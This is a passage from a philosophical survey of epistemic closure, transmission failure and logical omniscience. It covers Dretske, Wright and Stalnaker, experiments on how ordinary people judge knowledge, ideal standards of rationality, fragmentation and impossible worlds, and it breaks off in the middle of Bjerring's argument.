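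Contextualists, including DeRose and Stewart Cohen, try to keep closure without scepticism. They hold that the standards for applying the word "know" vary with the speaker's context. By ordinary standards, you know both that you have hands and that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, but by the standards of a seminar on scepticism, you know neither. The abominable conjunction isn't true by either standard, and it seems plausible only because the standards shift as we consider it. Dretske objects that this saves closure only by making it useless. As soon as you conclude "So I know that I'm not a brain in a vat", you raise a possibility that changes the standards, and by the new standards you didn't know your premise.

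### Closure without transmission

Someone who can't learn a conclusion from a particular deduction may still know it in some other way. Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, therefore separates two principles. According to the static principle, if p is knowable and we can know that p entails q, then q is knowable somehow. According to the transmission principle, we can always base knowledge of q on knowledge of p in such cases. Hawthorne's version of closure is a transmission principle, because it implies that the deduction itself gives the person knowledge.

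Deductions usually transmit justification. If you learn that Jones has eaten a lethal amount of a poisonous mushroom, that gives you a reason to believe he will soon die. But suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins whom you can't tell apart. You know that Jocelyn is out of town, and you see a girl who looks exactly like Jessica.

- Evidence: That girl looks exactly like Jessica.
- Premise: That girl is Jessica.
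- Conclusion: That girl is not Jocelyn.

You know that the girl is Jessica and that she isn't Jocelyn, and the first entails the second. But you couldn't have learned the second by deducing it from the first, because the girl's looks are a reason to think that she is Jessica only if you already have a reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn. If you had seen Jessica's name in her passport instead, you could have deduced that she wasn't Jocelyn without knowing where Jocelyn was. So whether you can learn a conclusion by deducing it from a premise depends on your evidence for the premise as well as on the two propositions.

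Wright gives a general recipe for such cases:

1. Take some evidence for p, and something that would undermine it, such as Jocelyn's being in town.
2. If you have no view about whether the underminer is true, you can't rationally treat the evidence as supporting p.
3. Now suppose that p entails that the underminer is false.
4. You could deduce this from p, but you must already have accepted it in order to accept p on this evidence. So the deduction can't give you your first reason to believe it.

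(Strictly, the girl's being Jessica entails that she isn't Jocelyn, not that Jocelyn is out of town, so in this case the underminer is the girl's being Jocelyn.)

Something similar happens with degrees of confidence. Suppose that before you reach the pen, you are 0.9 confident that it contains a zebra, 0.001 that it contains a painted mule, and 0.099 that it contains something that looks different from both. You then see a striped animal, which rules out the last possibility. Your confidence that it is a zebra rises to 0.9 divided by 0.901, or about 0.9989, but your confidence that it isn't a painted mule falls slightly, from 0.999 to about 0.9989. Hawthorne makes the same point about reading a football result in a newspaper, which can't raise your confidence that the newspaper hasn't misprinted that result. So Dretske was right that the animal's appearance is no evidence against its being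 a painted mule. But this is no objection to closure, because you are still at least as confident that it isn't a painted mule as you are that it is a zebra.

### Moore's proof of an external world

In a 1939 lecture, Moore held up his hands and argued, roughly, "Here is a hand; if there is a hand, there is an external world; so there is an external world". The argument is valid and most people think its premises are true, but hardly anyone thinks it is a good way to find out whether an external world exists.

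Wright argues that Moore's proof has the same flaw as the argument about the twins. Moore's evidence for his first premise is an experience of seeming to see a hand. This supports the premise only for someone who already accepts that there is a material world for experience to reveal, so the proof can't give anyone a first reason to accept that there is one. Wright allows that we may accept that there is a material world without having established it by investigation. If accepting it in this way counts as knowing it, static closure survives and the sceptic is wrong; otherwise, we are back to choosing between Dretske and the sceptic.

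The philosopher James Pryor rejects the diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant*, he thinks that perception justifies beliefs without any inference, a view called dogmatism. On this view, seeming to see a hand justifies you in believing that there is a hand as long as you have no reason to suspect that something is wrong. You don't first need a justification for believing in the material world, so Moore's proof can transmit justification to its conclusion. The proof seems useless because it can't persuade someone who doubts that there is a material world. She won't trust her experience of a hand, so she can't rationally accept the premise. On Pryor's view, the proof therefore can't settle a dispute with her, but its premise still supports its conclusion.

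Pryor is right about this distinction, but calculations like the one about the zebra are a problem for him. Roger White has used one against dogmatism. If you were a handless brain being deceived about hands, you would expect to seem to see a hand, so seeming to see one can't raise your confidence that you aren't such a brain. One reply, which Hawthorne connects with Williamson, is that your evidence is that there is a hand, not just that there seems to be one. This blocks the calculation, but a sceptic will ask what entitles you to such evidence. The calculation is also less clear for Moore's actual conclusion, because it is hard to say how likely you would be to seem to see a hand if there were no material world.

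Wedgwood argues that there are no interesting cases of transmission failure. He distinguishes the event of forming or reaffirming a belief from the lasting belief itself. When someone runs through Moore's proof and reaffirms that there is an external world, that event is rational partly because her beliefs in the premises are rational, so the inference transmits rationality. Her lasting belief in an external world is rational because it fits with everything else she believes. It never depended on this or any other inference, so no inference could have failed to transmit rationality to it. Becoming more confident of p by arguing from p to p is irrational, but Wedgwood thinks that other cases of begging the question may just be unhelpful moves in a debate.

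Wedgwood and Wright disagree less than they seem to. Wedgwood can accept that the girl's appearance shouldn't make you more confident that she isn't Jocelyn, which is most of what Wright wants to say. But he counts reaffirming a belief as transmission, even when the person gets no further reason to hold it. We usually want a deduction to give us such a reason. Wright's distinction, unlike Wedgwood's, separates the passport, which provides one, from the girl's face, which doesn't.

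### What people say about a parked car

Philosophers who defend closure often claim that it is part of how people ordinarily think about knowledge. Turri tested this claim in five experiments with adults in the United States, recruited online. In most of them, participants read about Mr Maxwell, who parked in space C8 that morning. At lunchtime his assistant asks whether the car is still there, since cars get stolen. In one version Maxwell looks carefully out of the window, and in the other he just thinks carefully. He then says that the car is in C8 and that nobody has stolen it. The fifth experiment used a similar story about a computer that hackers might have crashed.

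The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed that the character knew the ordinary fact (the car is in C8, or the computer is working) and that he or she knew its consequence (no theft, or no crash).

| Experiment | Participants | Looked: fact | Looked: consequence | Thought: fact | Thought: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different people rated each claim | 145 | 88% | 95% | 92% | 42% |
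| 2. The same people rated both | 123 | 95% | 80% | 81% | 36% |
| 4. Maxwell says "so it has not been stolen" | 153 | 92% | 86% | 86% | 36% |
| 5. Computer story | 160 | 87% | 92% | 81% | 50% |

In the third experiment, 80 people chose which of four combined statements best described Maxwell. When he had only thought about it, 25 of 40 chose the abominable conjunction, that he knows the car is in C8 but doesn't know that it hasn't been stolen. When he had looked, 3 of 40 did. Turri concludes that ordinary people may accept closure for perception but not for inference. If so, philosophers who reject closure aren't going against common sense. They could still be wrong, since many people also accept invalid arguments, and closure is supposed to hold whether or not people apply it.

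Wright's account of transmission suggests another explanation. Remembering where he parked gives Maxwell a reason to think that the car is in C8 only if he already has reason to think that nobody has stolen it. So he can't find out that it hasn't been stolen by deducing this from where it is. Seeing the car through the window, however, gives him a new reason to think that nobody has stolen it. Participants said that he didn't know that the car hadn't been stolen only when he was relying on memory, and so couldn't have learned this by the deduction. Having him say "so" would only draw attention to the bad deduction. The explanation doesn't fully justify their answers, because if he has no other reason to rule out theft, they shouldn't have said that he knows where the car is.

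Beebe and Monaghan, in *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology*, think this is where the participants went wrong. They repeated the experiment with 120 people and a seven-point scale. When Maxwell had only thought about it, 53% violated closure, compared with 18% when he had looked. But they suspected that people take Maxwell to see directly that nobody has stolen his car, so that the window version doesn't test closure. They therefore wrote a new story in which wizards sometimes destroy things and replace them with exact replicas, which Maxwell couldn't detect by looking. About three quarters of the participants then respected closure when he looked, and two thirds when he thought. However, many participants doubted that he knew where his car was to begin with, and Turri objected that the story was too fanciful.

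Beebe and Monaghan responded to this by giving 100 people more realistic stories. In one, James sees a red table in a shop, and his friend points out that a white table under red light would look the same. The case is close to Dretske's zebra case, but participants tended to agree both that James knew the table was red and that he knew it wasn't a white table under red light. Their ratings of the two claims differed little, whether or not James went back to look again.

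Finally, they gave Turri's own stories to 254 undergraduates and 208 professional mathematicians, who should be good at deduction but unfamiliar with this debate. The mathematicians violated closure less often. In the version where Maxwell had only thought about it, the undergraduates on average rated the claim that he knew where his car was 5.7 out of 7, and the mathematicians rated it 4.1. For the claim that he knew it hadn't been stolen, the averages were 3.5 and 2.5. So the mathematicians were more consistent mainly because they were less willing to say that he knew where his car was. This fits Beebe and Monaghan's view that the undergraduates' mistake was to grant him that knowledge too easily. But the mathematicians' two ratings were still more than a point and a half apart, so skill at deduction reduced the conflict with closure but didn't remove it.

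## What to expect of a reasoner who has not worked out the consequences

Hawthorne's closure principle gives a person knowledge only of what she has actually deduced. The standard logic of knowledge has no such condition. It goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who treated a person as knowing something when it is true in every situation compatible with what she knows. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, sets out two principles that hold in any logic of this kind:

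- **Axiom K.** If someone knows that if p then q, and she knows p, then she knows q.
- **Necessitation.** If p is a theorem of logic, she knows p.

In Hintikka's picture, a person knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with what she knows. She therefore knows every theorem of logic, since a theorem is true in every situation. And if she knows p and knows "if p then q", she also knows q, since q is true in every situation where both are true.

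Together the two principles make her logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows. Suppose that she knows p and knows r, and that p and r together entail q:

1. Because p and r entail q, "if p, then if r then q" is a theorem of logic.
2. By necessitation, she knows this theorem.
3. She knows p, so by axiom K she knows that if r then q.
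4. She knows r, so by axiom K again she knows q.

Each extra premise takes one more use of axiom K. The agent does no reasoning anywhere in the derivation. If knowledge worked this way, a beginner who had just learned the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win, because the answer follows from the rules. As Solaki remarks, many games would be pointless if players knew everything that followed from the position.

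A logic can avoid full omniscience and still attribute too much knowledge to people, for instance by implying that anyone who knows a proposition knows everything logically equivalent to it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it can't". But William had no idea what a nuclear war was, so being better at deduction wouldn't have enabled him to know the second proposition. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore make ignorance depend partly on whether a person grasps what a proposition is about.

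### Certainty in every logical truth

Credences, or degrees of confidence, raise the same difficulty. Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability has a credence of 1 in every logical truth and is at least as confident of each consequence of a claim as of the claim itself.

Few people recognise the following logical truth at first sight. It is called Peirce's law, after the logician Charles Peirce, and the arrow stands for "if ... then", read by the truth-table for "if":

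((p → q) → p) → p

A truth table, which covers every way for p and q to be true or false, shows that the law can't fail:

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | True |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False | True |

A logic student who has never seen the law might be 0.5 confident that it holds whatever p and q are. Probability theory requires her to be certain of it even before she tries to prove it. Jackson thinks a credence of 0.5 is understandable here, and it is hard to see what the student has done wrong.

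### What perfect consistency would cost

A truth table for two propositions has four lines, which are easy to check, but each further proposition doubles the number, so ten propositions need 1,024 lines. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) worked out what it would take to check 138 logically independent propositions for consistency line by line. He imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which is about as fast as anything could be.

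1. The table has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41.
2. Light crosses a proton in about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds, so the computer checks about 3 × 10^23 lines a second.
3. Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds. In that time the computer would check about 1.9 × 10^41 lines.
4. It would therefore have finished little more than half the table. The whole table would take about 37 billion years, and current estimates put the age of the universe at under 14 billion.

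Comparing the 138 beliefs two at a time would take only 9,453 comparisons, but it would miss some inconsistencies. Any two of the three beliefs about the heap of sand are consistent, and the conflict appears only when all three are taken together. Cherniak roughly estimates that an adult mind stores about three million items, so 138 beliefs is a very small number.

The calculation shows how much work one crude method takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that scheduling conference sessions and designing circuit boards pose the same kind of problem, and computers often solve large cases quickly by skipping most of the lines. Cherniak's other point is harder to avoid. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proved that, once a logic includes "all" and "some", no step-by-step procedure can settle in every case whether a conclusion follows.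 A perfect logician would therefore have to outdo every human being and every possible computer, even one with unlimited memory and time.

### Omniscience as a description or a simplification

Hardly anyone thinks that people consciously believe everything that follows from their beliefs. But Harman allowed that people implicitly believe many easy consequences, and one could extend this claim to all consequences, however hard they are to work out.

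We attribute beliefs to people partly to predict what they will do. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story. To find a hidden photograph, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and his opponent runs to the hiding place to save the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew what she wanted and which obvious conclusion she would draw. If we credited people with every consequence of their beliefs, we would predict that chess players never lose a won position. We could avoid such false predictions by defining an implicit belief as anything that follows from a person's explicit beliefs. But then everyone would be omniscient by definition, and we would learn nothing about a person by saying so.

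Psychologists have also found that people's success with a logical problem depends on what it is about. In the selection task, people choose which evidence they need to check to test a conditional rule. Solaki reports that they do much better when the rule resembles a familiar social norm. If we describe their implicit beliefs only in terms of logical consequence, we leave out this difference.

Hintikka held that logic shows which conclusions we may draw if we want to and are clever enough, not which ones we must draw. On this reading, "she knows q" in his logic means something like "she could come to know q without any more information about the world". This is worth studying, but "could" has to ignore every limit on her time and memory, so it isn't clear that the logic still describes her.

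Another defence treats omniscience as a simplification, like the frictionless planes of elementary physics. On this view, limited memory and careless slips are like friction, and ignoring them at first helps us understand reasoning. Solaki replies that we have no grounds for thinking that people would reason perfectly if nothing interfered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* adds that physicists later put the friction back and get a more accurate theory, whereas philosophers often treat their results about ideal reasoners as final.

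Hooker's *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994) distinguishes idealisations that change only quantities, which we can reverse, from degenerate ones, which we can't. Ignoring friction is reversible, because friction can be as small as we like. But if we assume that a reasoner already believes every consequence of her beliefs, she has nothing left to infer, and a theory of inference loses its subject matter. The assumption does much less harm where the logic is easy. When we ask how confident the woman who heard the rain should be that the streets are wet, we lose little by assuming that she can use modus ponens.

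### The least a believer must do

Cherniak proposes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her. He argues for this by ruling out two alternatives. If having beliefs required no rationality, so that people believed whatever they would say yes to, we could predict nothing from their beliefs. If it required perfect rationality, no human being would have beliefs, and Holmes could not have explained his opponent's behaviour by her beliefs.

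He illustrates the minimum with a person who supposedly believes that it is raining, that if it rains the dam will break, and that she is below the dam and would drown. She doesn't want to die. If she never concludes that the dam will break, however useful that would be, and fails in the same way on every other matter, we have no reason to credit her with these beliefs. Some of her inferences must be useful to her as well as valid. Someone who went from p to "p and p", and then to "p and p and p", would be reasoning validly, but none of it would help her decide what to do. She must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given her beliefs, because otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually pass the test.

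People therefore need some way to select useful inferences. Cherniak points out that they can't always do this by inference, since they would then have to select those inferences too. He concludes that much of the selecting must happen without reasoning, through learned habits or evolved abilities.

Cherniak's condition allows that a believer may be unable to make some particular simple inference, provided she can make enough others. Evnine disagrees in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. Boghossian's account of concepts would support Evnine about modus ponens, since on that account nobody who was unable to reason by modus ponens could have the concept "if".

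Harman and Cherniak both give good reasons not to demand omniscience of limited minds. But Cherniak's minimum is a condition for having beliefs, and someone can meet it while reasoning very badly. It is natural to add that people must remove inconsistencies when they notice them. Kukla, in *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, objects that a person could satisfy this requirement by paying no attention to what follows from her beliefs, so it gives us no grounds for criticising someone who refuses to look for inconsistencies or to think about anything.

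### A standard that nobody meets

Philosophers such as David Christensen, Declan Smithies and Michael Titelbaum defend ideal standards of rationality that no human being fully meets. On this approach, logical omniscience can be a perfect score against which we measure how well real people do. Someone who finds a few inconsistencies in her beliefs then does better than someone who never looks for any, so the approach avoids Kukla's problem.

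The obvious objection to requiring people to believe every logical truth is that ought implies can, and nobody can believe them all.

One answer uses Steinberger's distinction between evaluating and guiding. The principle applies to what we tell people to do, and the ideal is a standard for evaluating their reasoning. Similarly, a map with a street missing is a worse map, even if the mapmaker could not have found out about the street. Another answer is that people can be irrational without being able to help it. Someone with paranoia may be unable to stop believing that the neighbours are spying on him, but that doesn't make his belief rational.

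The paranoia example proves less than it seems to. The man fails to do what healthy people manage every day, but no finite creature can be omniscient, not even, as Cherniak says, one with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. So the ideal can't describe how a healthy mind works. The comparison with the map is better, because it supports an ideal for sets of beliefs, but it leaves open whether a person whose beliefs fall short of the ideal has *reasoned* badly.

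### Whether it helps to come closer

An ideal may be a poor standard if getting closer to it brings no benefit. An applicant who comes second for her dream job gets no part of the job, but someone who speaks a language moderately well already has many of the benefits of fluency. As Jackson explains, Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that coherence is like fluency, because the closer a person's credences are to coherence, the more she gets of what makes coherence worth having.

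One benefit of more coherent credences is that they reduce sure losses. Suppose someone is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confident that it won't. She would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her credences were both 0.55, she would lose only 10 cents. Similarly, a student who is 0.8 confident of Peirce's law, a logical truth, would accept 80 cents for a ticket that pays the buyer a dollar if the law is true, so she would be sure to lose 20 cents. At 0.9 she would lose 10 cents.

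The other benefit is accuracy. We can measure how far credences are from the truth by taking 1 as the right credence in a truth and 0 as the right credence in a falsehood, squaring each error and adding them up:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
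| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving straight towards 0.5 and 0.5 makes her more accurate whatever happens. Jumping to 0.9 and 0.1 makes her just as coherent, but far less accurate if it stays dry. So Staffel claims only that *some* ways of becoming more coherent guarantee an improvement. She offers the theory as a way of evaluating thinkers, and says it isn't a guide to how a particular person should change her credences. Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about imperfect thinkers, who might have hoped to use the theory.

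Logical truths also raise a difficulty. Suppose one student is 0.5 confident of Peirce's law because she hasn't worked it out yet, and another is certain of it because he likes the look of it. He can't lose money by betting on it, and his credence is perfectly accurate. By both measures he does better than she does, yet most people would say she is the rational one.

Staffel's answer is that each student is rational in one way and not in the other. It relies on the distinction between having good grounds for an attitude and holding it on those grounds. Both students have good grounds for certainty, but he is not certain on those grounds. She responds properly to what she has worked out, but logic supports a different attitude from hers.

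Jackson raises two worries about this answer. First, philosophers usually assume that nobody can hold an attitude on good grounds unless there are good grounds for it, and Staffel has to give that up for the careful student. Second, the answer assumes that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including truths no human could work out. Smithies accepts this because he thinks our grounds for believing truths of logic come from the logical facts themselves, not from our experience or reasoning. Jackson suspects that the right view of evidence lies between this and the view that people have only the grounds they can recognise.

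Jackson's middle position is attractive, and it fits both Kearl's birdwatchers and the students. It makes sense to tell the careful student that she has all she needs to establish Peirce's law, because she can fill in the truth table in a minute. It is much less clear what we would mean by telling her the same about a theorem whose proof is too long for anyone to write out.

### Reasoning that is still under way

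The careful student's credence looks strange only if we treat it as her final view. Suppose she starts to fill in the table. After two lines, both true, she is 0.8 confident that the law holds, and after two more she is certain.

In *Unfinished Business*, Staffel (2025) calls the attitudes a person forms while she is still reasoning "transitional" and those that conclude her reasoning "terminal". Staffel also distinguishes being rational *pro tem*, or for the time being, from being rational *pro toto*, or all things considered. The student's credence of 0.8 is rational for the time being, because it fits the part of the table she has completed, but not all things considered, because the whole table supports certainty. If she had become certain after two lines, with half of the possibilities unchecked, her certainty would have been rational all things considered but not for the time being.

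This answer improves on the earlier one because it explains why the student is doing well without our having to say that she has good grounds for an unsupported attitude. We judge her credence as a stage on the way to a conclusion. The answer also explains why she might be unwilling to bet on the law at odds that match her credence. She could easily find out for certain first, so she has no reason to treat 0.8 as settled.

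The proposal is harder to apply when it is unclear where the reasoning ends. If the examination finishes after the student's second line, she has to answer with what she has, and 0.8 seems to become her terminal attitude. If we call that attitude irrational all things considered, although she did everything right in the time available, we are back to the ideal standard and must again explain why it applies to her. If we don't, we have to judge terminal attitudes too by how much work a person had time for. Mathematicians can leave a problem alone for years and keep the same middling credence in its answer. In a sense nobody ever finishes reasoning, since every belief has infinitely many consequences.

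### Crediting others with what we know

To judge what a reasoner should have worked out, we also need to know what information she had, and people often get this wrong. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani gave participants short stories about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library. What, if anything, follows?

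It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, because nothing in the story suggests that Taylor knows about the globe. Yet many participants answered that Taylor knows, or believes, that the password is "pear". Bio and Khemlani call this an omniscience error. Even the logic of ideal knowers doesn't support the participants' answer, since axiom K gives Taylor the conclusion only if Taylor knows both premises.

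In the first five experiments, participants built their answers by clicking on phrases such as "Taylor", "knows that" and "nothing follows". In the sixth, they typed their answers freely. In the first three experiments and the sixth, half the stories put the character in the same room as the object, so it would be natural to suppose that she had seen it. The last column therefore gives errors only for stories in which she had no access to the room.

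| Experiment | Participants | Omniscience errors | Errors when the room was inaccessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Basic version | 54 | 44% | 33% |
| 1b. Verbs in the story differ from those in the answers | 43 | 50% | 46% |
| 1c. "You discover that" there is a globe | 43 | 39% | 34% |
| 1d. The story denies that the character knows about the object | 45 | 27% | 27% |
| 1e. As 1d, and the question asks what you, or the character, can conclude | 55 | 17% | 17% |
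| 2. Typed answers | 55 | 13% | No reliable difference |

The high figures in the first rows are partly due to the method, because a button marked "knows that" prompts people to use it. The typed answers are better evidence of what people would conclude unprompted. Even in those answers, participants made the error in 22% of the stories that required modus ponens, though in only 5% of those that required modus tollens. In experiment 1d, more than a quarter of the answers said the character knew the password, even though participants had just read that the character did not know about the object.

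In another experiment, with 45 participants, the character knew both premises. In a typical story, Sammy knows that if it is July then the animal is a fox, and knows that it is July. 77% of answers were that Sammy *knows* that it is a fox, and only 10% were simply that it is a fox. So people assume that others have drawn an easy conclusion from what they know, much as Cherniak would expect. Sammy might never have put the two facts together, but it would be hard to predict other people's behaviour without making this assumption.

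Bio and Khemlani attribute the errors to how people keep track of other minds. On their theory, a participant pictures the possibility that Taylor's conditional describes, with a globe and the password "pear", and mentally labels the picture as Taylor's. On reading that there is a globe, the participant should start a separate picture of the facts. Adding the globe to the existing picture takes less effort, but that picture is still labelled as Taylor's, so the participant attributes their own conclusion to Taylor.

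## How deduction can teach a reasoner something new

People often learn by deduction. If Sammy knows that it is July, and that the animal is a fox if it is July, Sammy can work out what the animal is without looking at it. But the premises of a valid deduction seem to contain its conclusion already, so it isn't obvious what Sammy gains by drawing the conclusion.

The puzzle is sharpest for philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker, who identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be. If we consider only rain and streets, there are four:

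| World | Did it rain? | Are the streets wet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

On this view, to believe a proposition is to rule out the worlds in which it is false. The woman who believes that it rained rules out worlds 3 and 4. Adding the belief that the streets are wet if it rained rules out world 2, which leaves only world 1. The conclusion that the streets are wet would rule out worlds 2 and 4, but she has already ruled out both, so the inference changes nothing.

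The problem is even worse for logical truths. Peirce's law and "it rained or it didn't" are both true in all four worlds, so on this view they are the same proposition, and there is only one necessary truth, which everyone believes.

Stalnaker has a reason to accept these results and explain them away. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that, on his view, someone who believes that it rained is in a state that, under good conditions, she would be in only if it rained. If it can't rain without the streets getting wet, then under those conditions she would also be in that state only if the streets were wet. So the closure of belief under entailment follows from his theory of what belief is, not just from the mathematics. In *The Problem of Deduction*, Stalnaker (2012) takes up the puzzle as part of a theory of inquiry, the activity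 of finding out how the world is.

### Learning about sentences

Stalnaker's first solution is that in logic and mathematics we learn facts about sentences. Before the student fills in the truth table, she doesn't know whether the formula for Peirce's law expresses the necessary truth or something that could be false. Its symbols could have meant something else, so there are possible worlds in which the formula expresses a falsehood, and she can rule these out.

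This is plausible for an unfamiliar formula, but less so for other cases. Bjerring and Tang report Mark Jago's objection that a chess player who misses a winning strategy doesn't seem to lack knowledge about language. They also report Hartry Field's example of two people, one who believes that she can trisect a 60-degree angle and another who believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, but the first person reaches for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain this difference in behaviour.

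Stalnaker himself saw that the repair isn't enough, because what we know about sentences has consequences too. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that applying modus ponens to sentences that express truths always yields another that does. It follows that every theorem of the system expresses a truth. If her beliefs include everything that follows from them, she knows that each theorem expresses a truth, however long its proof.

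### Putting fragments together

His second repair is fragmentation, the idea that a person has several separate bodies of belief, each guiding her in different circumstances. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could get around town with these beliefs as long as he didn't use all three at once.

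Suppose the woman's memory of the rain is at work when she decides whether to water the garden, and her belief that rain means wet streets is at work when she plans her walk. We can represent each fragment by the worlds it leaves open:

| Body of belief | Worlds left open | Are the streets wet? |
|---|---|---|
| Garden: it rained | 1, 2 | Undecided |
| Walk: if it rained, the streets are wet | 1, 3, 4 | Undecided |
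| The two combined | 1 | Yes |

On the usual version of the theory, a person believes something if at least one of her fragments rules out its falsehood. So she believes both premises but not the conclusion. When she has to choose her shoes, she combines the fragments and keeps only the worlds that both leave open. This rules out dry streets for the first time, although she has no new evidence. If the fragments conflict, as Lewis's did, no worlds are left, and she has to give something up.

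Stalnaker also imagines a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they contain the information about whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on it until someone adds a third component that combines their outputs. On this view, deduction lets a person use information she already had.

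### Deductions from a single premise

The woman's two premises were in different fragments, but people also learn from deductions with only one premise, where there seems to be nothing to combine. For example, we could join the axioms of arithmetic into one long sentence and deduce a theorem from it. One could reply that this combined axiom and the rules of inference are in separate fragments. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal finds this ad hoc, because someone trying to win a chess game can surely keep the rules and the position of the pieces in one body of belief.

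Bjerring and Tang turn this into a general argument. Suppose that one fragment contains a few premises, which the person understands, and the simple rules needed to prove some distant conclusion from them:

1. The first new line of the proof follows from the premises by one of the rules.
2. A possible world in which the premises and the rule hold, but the new line doesn't, would contain a contradiction, so there is no such world.
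3. So the line is true in every world that the fragment leaves open, which means that the person believes it.
4. The same goes for each later line, and so for the conclusion.

A person with two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" in one fragment would therefore know extremely complicated consequences without working them out.

Someone could avoid this by dividing the mind further, so that no fragment contains both the premises and the rules. But then we couldn't expect a person who believes that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, to conclude that it has many fountains. Another reply is that she may know modus ponens as a general pattern without knowing every instance of it. Bjerring and Tang answer that if she understands the sentences, it is hard to see why she would fail to recognise the instance. I also doubt that the possible-worlds theory has room for this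 reply. A general truth about all sentences entails each of its instances, so someone who believes the general truth should believe the instances too.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a different explanation of why we can't always use our information. A machine might take in two formulas at a time and test whether the first entails the second. It may correctly answer yes for the first and second formulas of a proof, and yes for the second and third, but fail when given the first and third. It fails because of how it processes its inputs, so we don't have to divide its information into separate bodies. This explanation fits proofs better than fragmentation does, but it assumes that the mind works on something like sentences, an assumption Stalnaker's theory of belief was meant to avoid. The paper claims only to show what a solution to the problem of omniscience would need,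 not to have solved it.

### Belief as an answer to a question

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people doing a crossword who need an English word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. So whether a person can use a piece of information may depend on the question she is trying to answer.

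Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek make this part of their accounts of belief. They treat a question as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. "Did it rain?" divides the four worlds into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, without distinguishing between worlds in the same group. A belief that answers the question has to rule out whole groups. Believing that it rained rules out {3, 4}.

The conclusion "it rained or the streets are wet" follows from the single premise that it rained. It is true in worlds 1, 2 and 3 but false in world 4, so it splits the second group and doesn't answer the question. To believe it, she has to take up a finer question that also covers the streets. So a deduction from one premise can change her state of mind, and she doesn't need to draw conclusions like "it rained or pigs can fly" if she has never wondered about pigs.

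This improves on simple fragmentation, but it can't explain how someone learns a logical truth. Peirce's law is true in every possible world, so no way of dividing the worlds separates those where it is true from those where it is false. Also, once someone has taken up a fine enough question, she believes everything that follows from her answer and doesn't split any of the groups of worlds that the question distinguishes. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, find a similar limit in theories that treat intentions as answers to the question of what to do. The simplest of these theories still imply that anyone who intends one thing intends everything equivalent to it.

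### Impossible worlds

In 1975 Hintikka suggested a bolder change to the logic of knowledge he had founded, which was to allow logically impossible worlds. We can add a fifth world to the table, where it rained, the streets are wet if it rained, and the streets are not wet. No such world could exist, but it represents how things might seem to someone who hasn't put the premises together. When she concludes that the streets are wet, she rules this world out, so on this view deduction teaches her something in the same way as looking out of the window does.

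The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. If we include all of them, nothing follows from anything a person believes, not even "it rained" from "it rained and the streets are wet". So it seems that a competent reasoner should rule out blatantly impossible worlds, but subtly impossible ones, whose contradictions take a long proof to find, may remain open to her.

Bjerring proved in 2013 that this doesn't work if worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true there. Call a world easily refutable if a few simple steps lead from sentences that are true in it to a contradiction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

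1. Take any complete world that is impossible. Some sentences true in it lead to a contradiction, perhaps only by a proof a million lines long.
2. Go through the proof and check whether each line is true in that world. If they all are, the contradiction in the last line is also true there, and the world is easily refutable.
3. If not, there is a first line that isn't true there. Since the world is complete, the negation of that line is true there.
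4. That line follows in one simple step from earlier lines, which are all true there. So one step produces the line, which contradicts its negation, and again the world is easily refutable.

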